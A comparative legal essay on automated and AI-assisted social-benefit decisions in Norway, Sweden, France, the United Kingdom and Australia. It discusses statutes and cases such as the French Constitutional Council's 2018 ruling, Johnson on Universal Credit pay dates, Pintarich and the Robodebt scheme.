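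The Norwegian word for discretion, *skjønn*, covers both evaluating open terms such as "necessary" and choosing the outcome. The rule therefore restricts programs in many cases that German lawyers would call bound. Its wording mentions only conditions, but it would be odd to bar a program from assessing whether support is necessary and then let it decide freely whether to pay.

The exception for undoubted cases is sensible, but someone has to decide which cases are beyond doubt. If a benefit requires that a person's ability to work is "substantially" reduced, a patient in a long coma clearly qualifies, and a program could identify such a case from a hospital code. It would be less safe to use a statistical model to decide which cases are beyond doubt, for example by treating every prediction above 98 per cent as certain.

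NAV developed a machine-learning model to predict how long a person's sick leave would last, to help advisers decide whether a meeting with the employer was needed. The Norwegian data protection authority concluded in 2022 that NAV could use such a model to support advisers, but doubted that existing law allowed NAV to train it on the data of so many people. Germany has since answered that question for its own authorities with section 67c SGB X.

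In June 2025 the Norwegian parliament passed a new Public Administration Act to replace the one from 1967. In 2019 the commission that prepared the reform had proposed that the government could allow full automation in particular fields by regulation. Authorities would not have needed a regulation to automate decisions that hardly intrude on anyone. The permission required would therefore have depended on how much a decision affected the person, which is not the case under the German provisions. It is uncertain whether the Act was in force in December 2026. Special statutes normally take precedence over general procedural law in Norway, so the stricter rule in the NAV Act probably still applies to benefit decisions.

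### Sweden: general permission and the Trelleborg experience

Sweden has the shortest rule on automated decisions. Under section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one official, several officials together or an automated process can make a decision. The section does not exclude discretionary decisions, prescribe tests or distinguish between kinds of software. Each authority chooses its own procedures, within the limits of the benefit statutes and the GDPR. Because section 28 contains no safeguards of its own, it is doubtful that it would satisfy Article 22 GDPR if an authority used a model that predicts how claimants will behave.

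Trelleborg, in southern Sweden, began automating social assistance before this rule existed. People renewed their applications online, and software collected data from other agencies, compared them with the application and calculated the benefit. Caseworkers still assessed new applicants. The municipality reported that decisions which used to take days now took less than a day, that it needed three caseworkers instead of eleven, and that fewer people depended on assistance.

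The time saving is credible, because renewing an unchanged claim is mostly comparison and arithmetic. The fall in the number of recipients is weaker evidence of automation's effect, because Trelleborg also reorganised its help for jobseekers in the same period and the Swedish labour market was doing well. Some people might also have stopped applying because they could not cope with the online form.

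Social assistance in Sweden is supposed to secure a reasonable standard of living after an individual assessment. When the municipality of Kungsbacka wanted to copy the Trelleborg model, 12 of its 16 caseworkers resigned, many because they thought the work could not be automated this way. A social workers' union complained to the parliamentary ombudsman that Trelleborg would not explain how its software reached decisions.

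The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code. The municipality refused, but an administrative court of appeal held that the code was an official document covered by Sweden's principle of public access. The published code did not make the process easy to understand, and the files contained the personal data of several hundred people. A list of the rules in ordinary language would probably have been safer and more useful to claimants.

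It was also doubtful whether the Local Government Act allowed Trelleborg's software to make decisions, because the Act let a municipal board delegate decisions to people and did not mention software. Parliament amended the Act with effect from July 2022 to permit automated municipal decisions. Swedish claimants can appeal to an administrative court, and the authority first checks whether the decision is obviously wrong and should be corrected, but section 28 gives them no separate right to have a person decide.

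### France: no algorithm that rewrites its own rules

France's 2018 data protection act permitted administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged this before the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect. They argued that authorities would hand over their rule-making power to algorithms that set their own rules.

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the provision because of its safeguards. The algorithm may assess a person's situation only according to rules and criteria the authority has defined in advance. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If secrecy rules prevent the explanation, the authority may not base the decision solely on the algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health data, and a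 program may not decide an administrative appeal alone.

The act also requires the authority to control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. The Council inferred from this duty that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and validation.

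This prohibition covers only systems that revise their own rules, although it is often described as a ban on machine learning. Developers could train a model on old cases, freeze it so that it no longer revises its rules, and have the authority validate it. The duty to explain is the greater obstacle, because a frozen model with thousands of weights may be as hard to explain as one that is still learning. France thus requires an explanation of the individual result, whereas the Austrian government would accept a good forecast of results in general.

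The Council's rule also applies only if the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so a decision could fall outside it if an official approves a self-learning program's recommendation. The authority would then have to show that the official actually contributed to the decision. Since the SCHUFA judgment, it also has to consider whether the recommendation was itself the decision under EU law.

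### The rules compared, and the driving licence

| | Discretion excluded? | Who chooses the procedures? | Learning systems | Human decision on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | No, if the matter is suitable | Ministry or deciding authority, by regulation | Possible after a documented test, normally not if they keep changing themselves | Yes, within two weeks and without reasons |
| Finland | Yes, where a case needs individual consideration that no official has given it | The authority | Not for the decision, because people must write the rules | Yes, by free review, except after a full grant |
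| Norway (NAV) | Yes, unless the outcome is beyond doubt | NAV | Not mentioned | Yes, by manual review |
| Sweden | No | The authority | Not mentioned | No separate right |
| France | No, but people must set the criteria in advance | The authority | Not as the sole basis if they revise their own rules unchecked | Yes, by administrative appeal |

In Austria, the man who needs 3,200 euros for a driving licence would apply to the AMS for support to which nobody has a legal right. The AMS grants it under private law, without an administrative act, so section 18a and its objection do not apply. He would have to rely mainly on Article 22 GDPR.

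If Austria made the support an administrative act, a ministry could approve a fixed rule, such as paying 2,500 euros to anyone with a written job offer and no bus. The program would pay him 2,500 euros. To get the remaining 700 euros, he would have to object, temporarily lose the 2,500, and hope an official decided before his December deadline.

In Finland, an official would first have to assess whether he needs the licence and whether the cost is reasonable. A program could then issue the decision. In Norway, a program could not grant the money, because it is not beyond doubt that he will pass both tests by December. It could perhaps refuse someone whose record shows he already has the licence.

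Section 28 would not prevent a Swedish authority from automating the whole decision. If the benefit rules required an individual assessment, an automated decision that ignored the bus timetable would still be unlawful, but the man would have to prove this on appeal. A French authority could automate the decision if it had fixed the criteria in advance, but a person would have to handle his appeal.

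If an official approves a recommended refusal with a click, most of these rules no longer clearly apply, as in Germany. French law still helps the claimant, because the duty to disclose and explain an algorithm also covers decisions based only partly on one. He could ask which data the program used, how it weighted them and how much it contributed to the refusal, and so find out that nobody had entered the time of the first bus.

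## The United Kingdom and Australia

Neither the United Kingdom nor Australia has a general rule that reserves discretion for people. A claimant challenging an AI-assisted benefit decision would turn instead to the common law, which judges have developed case by case. Two of its rules, both much older than benefits software, partly serve the same purpose. One determines who may use a public power, and the other limits how far that person may settle cases in advance.

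### Who may use the power

If Parliament gives a power to a particular person, only that person may use it, unless the law allows them to pass it on. Taken literally, this rule would require the social security minister to read every application. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), however, the English Court of Appeal held that officials may use a minister's powers in the minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Australian statutes often let the head of an agency delegate powers in writing.

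An official may take advice but must still make the decision. If the start-up allowance for the bicycle repair shop were a British benefit, the woman could argue that the official who clicked "approve" after eight seconds had let a program use a power that belonged to the minister and his staff. The department would reply that a program is a tool, like a calculator, and that the official who uses it still decides. This argument is convincing when the program adds up rent and heating, but less convincing when it weighs an old insolvency against a business plan, because the law gave that judgment to the official.

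*Carltona* does not clearly help the department either, because it covers officials who act for a minister, and a program is not an official.

### Policies and the duty to listen

An authority also may not apply a policy so rigidly that it cannot consider an individual's circumstances. English lawyers call this fettering a discretion. The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reached the House of Lords, then the highest court, in 1970. The Board of Trade could give grants towards new equipment, but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each.

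The company lost because officials had considered its arguments before refusing. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

A ceiling of 2,500 euros for driving licences would pass this test if an official were willing to hear why the man needs 3,200, but not if the payment field rejected any higher amount. Applying the ceiling that rigidly is close to the German error of failing to exercise discretion, but under the common-law rule more depends on the applicant. Although British authorities must make reasonable enquiries, someone who does not know that exceptions are possible may never raise the new point that officials are supposed to listen to.

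Counsel, a magazine for barristers, warns that a lack of human oversight may amount to fettering discretion or unlawful delegation. It gives the example of a statute that expressly allows computers to make decisions.

### Attributing a computer's decision to an official

Under section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, either an officer acting for the minister or a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible can make a social security decision. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has a similar provision, section 6A, which Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists as "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The law treats a decision made by a program under the control of the Secretary, who heads the department, as the Secretary's own. Australia uses the same approach in other legislation, such as the *National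 Health Act 1953* (AustLII edition).

These provisions authorise computers to make decisions, and they give the claimant a decision to appeal against and an opposing party to name. But they do not identify anyone who considered the claimant's circumstances, because the officer responsible for a computer's operation may be an engineer who maintains it and has never read a claim.

Section 6A can attribute a judgement to the Secretary when no person has made one. *Carltona* also relies on a fiction, since it treats an official's decision as the minister's, but in that case an official had actually decided.

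Neither provision excludes discretionary benefits, so a department could argue that Parliament has allowed programs to exercise discretion. But a computer's decision probably has to meet the same legal standards as an official's. If the program could not take account of the bus timetable, the department fettered its discretion, whoever the statute names as the decision-maker. Statutory attribution therefore determines who is responsible for a decision, but not who exercised judgement in making it.

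The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has stressed that it does not make automated decisions and only automates rule-based processing steps, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE. Yet the department's witnesses told the Court of Appeal that a computer, not its officers, calculates each monthly award of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Both statements can be true only if calculating the award counts as a processing step, but to a claimant with rent to pay, the amount is most of the decision.

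### Johnson and the moving payday

The Court of Appeal decided *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a case brought by four working mothers. Universal Credit depends on a claimant's earnings in monthly assessment periods, which run from the date of her claim. Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When a month ended on a weekend, her pay arrived early and fell into the previous period, so that period contained two months' wages and another contained none.

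This did not even out, because parents could earn a certain amount each month, the work allowance, before their benefit fell. In 2018 the allowance for these claimants was £192, and the computer deducted 63 per cent of earnings above it from the benefit. Ms Johnson earned £472 a month. The deduction was about £176 in a period with one wage, about £474 with two and zero with none. She lost about £121 of benefit each time two wages fell in the same period, because she could not use the allowance in the month without pay.

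According to the dates in the judgment, this happened four times in 2018, which fits her estimate of losing about £500 a year. The women said the swings also led to rent arrears, overdrafts and the use of food banks. One turned down a promotion because being paid two of the higher wages in one period would have ended her benefit for that month.

A lower court had read the regulations flexibly, allowing the department to move a wage to the period it belonged to. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading, accepting that the regulations were meant to let a computer calculate awards without an officer "able to make an evaluative determination" and that a general power to adjust earnings would defeat this purpose. The court thus treated the needs of automation as a legitimate guide to interpreting the rules.

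When a payday fell on a weekend, the Universal Credit program could count two wages in one period. The department argued that changing the program would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose replied that anyone can predict from a calendar when a payday will fall on a weekend, and she could not accept that developers were unable to make the program recognise two similar wages in one period and move one of them. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants, and it discouraged work, which Universal Credit was supposed to encourage. The court held that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix it.

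The court declared the calculation method "irrational and unlawful" for such employees, as quoted by the Upper Tribunal (2023), which later had to work out the ruling's legal effect. In November 2020 the government amended the regulations to let the department move a wage to another period.

Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* describes the case as a collision between automated processes and claimants' lives. But the regulations gave officials no discretion here, and it was the minister who acted irrationally by leaving the rules unchanged. *Johnson* is therefore useful for challenging a predictable defect that affects many people, but much less useful to one person with an unusual hardship. Lady Justice Rose called the threshold for irrationality very high, and she saw nothing odd in claimants with truly irregular earnings losing their allowance in months without pay.

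### Meaningful human involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

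Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful". Article 22D lets the minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count, so a future government could declare a brief check sufficient.

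The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision". Travers Smith's briefing *UK's data protection reforms take effect* contrasts a reviewer who has the discretion to change the outcome with one who rubber-stamps it. The ICO has reason to explain the term, since its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply it inconsistently. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells reported that the final guidance was due in the summer. It is uncertain whether the ICO has published it, so the draft shows the regulator's thinking but is not yet a settled standard.

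The official who approved the refusal in eight seconds could have changed it, but a court would probably still consider his approval rubber-stamping, especially if the recommendation was based on a score.

However, the woman would gain less from this than in Germany, because if the click was not meaningful, the refusal is an automated decision, which the UK now generally allows. The department would have to tell her about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wanted it. Stricter conditions apply only to sensitive data, such as health data. For a decision about a disability benefit, the department would need either her explicit consent or both a law that permits the decision and a substantial public interest. It might well cite section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* as that law.

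British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU. A claimant whose refusal depended on a score can therefore be less sure in the UK than in Germany that a court will treat the score itself as the decision. She can still argue under the common law that no one considered what she had to say.

### Pintarich and the unread letter

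In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether there is a decision if nobody made up their mind. The software in that case was only a letter template.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, which it had discretion to do. An official, Mr Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich by telephone. According to Celantano's notes, Pintarich was to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that after the payment it would "all be over and done with", and asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

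Mr Celantano keyed some information into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent out a letter he had not read. The letter said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him it was still considering the interest, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest. He argued that the office had already waived nearly all of it through the letter and could not decide again.

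Two of the three judges ruled against him, although all three thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out the majority's test, under which a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. There was no decision to waive the interest, because Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion about it. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

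The majority admitted that this might seem unfair, but thought such situations were likely to be rare. It also did not let Pintarich argue that the letter was a binding contract or a promise the office could not go back on, because he raised these points too late.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether an authorised official had acted within the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. In his view, a manager who dictates a letter and signs the typist's faulty version without reading it has still made a decision, and using a template made no difference. He also thought the idea of a decision had to change as programs increasingly made decisions without human thought, and he doubted that such cases would remain rare.

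Kerr's approach is fairer to people who rely on official letters. Under the majority's test, an agency can benefit from its own carelessness, since the person who knows whether anyone reached a conclusion works for the agency. German law is closer to Kerr's approach, because an administrative act takes effect with the content the authority communicates. The majority's concern still has some weight, because without its test a typing error in a template could cost the public A$300,000. But a power to correct obvious mistakes would be a less drastic remedy than declaring that there was no decision.

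The majority's test may not help the woman with the repair shop. Although nobody thought about her refusal either, the official who clicked meant to refuse, whereas Mr Celantano never meant to waive the interest. That intention may be enough of a mental process for a decision to exist, even if it is a bad decision. If a court found that it was not enough, her application would still be pending. That would be better for her than a refusal, but she would still not have the money for tools.

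If a computer program refuses a claim under an arrangement covered by section 6A, the refusal counts as a decision even if no official considered the claim. If an official takes part without considering the claim, the section may not apply, and the claimant can argue under *Pintarich* that no decision was made. An agency might therefore face less legal risk if it automates the refusal fully than if it involves such an official.

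### Robodebt

The best-known failure of automation in Australian social security, popularly known as Robodebt, used much simpler mathematics than any AI system. The government approved the scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits and expanded it the next year. The law based many benefits on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office held annual figures. Where those figures did not match what someone had reported, and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the scheme divided the annual income evenly across the recorded period of employment, often the whole year.

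Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly received benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. If the record showed the job as lasting all year, the program would assume she had earned A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, it would conclude she had been overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on benefits. She would get a demand for A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

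Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. The scheme also left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Officials had previously averaged incomes in some cases, but they had also obtained wage records from employers. The scheme largely dropped that step, which is why it could contact so many more people.

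In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated this way was invalid, and it stopped relying on averages alone. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

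A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 under the former judge Catherine Holmes. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal ministers took to cabinet did not disclose the need to change the law. The commission also heard from families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands.

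Robodebt's central defect was an unlawful calculation. The program exercised no discretion, since it only divided one number by another as instructed. An official who did the same sum by hand would have produced the same unlawful debt. Section 6A could not have cured this, because attributing a wrong calculation to the Secretary does not correct it. People were still needed, mainly to find out what claimants had earned in each fortnight. Requiring evidence of those actual earnings would have stopped the scheme, but reserving discretionary decisions for officials would not have.

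### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government. Under this framework, agencies would explain in plain language where they use automation, give people a clear route to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Commission also recommended a body that could monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted these proposals, at least in principle, in November 2023.

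The Attorney-General's Department then consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Its questions included whether safeguards should depend on a system's risk and how agencies should notify the people affected. It is uncertain whether the government has since introduced a bill. Until parliament passes one, Australia relies on separate provisions such as section 6A, the general rules of administrative law and non-binding guidance for agencies.

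Australia's Parliament has already passed a narrower change to the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, the privacy policies of federal agencies and many companies must describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make with personal information, when those decisions could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty also applies to programs that perform a task "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so it would probably cover a program that recommends refusals to an official. But a privacy policy describes only kinds of decisions, so a claimant who reads it will still not know whether a program recommended her refusal.
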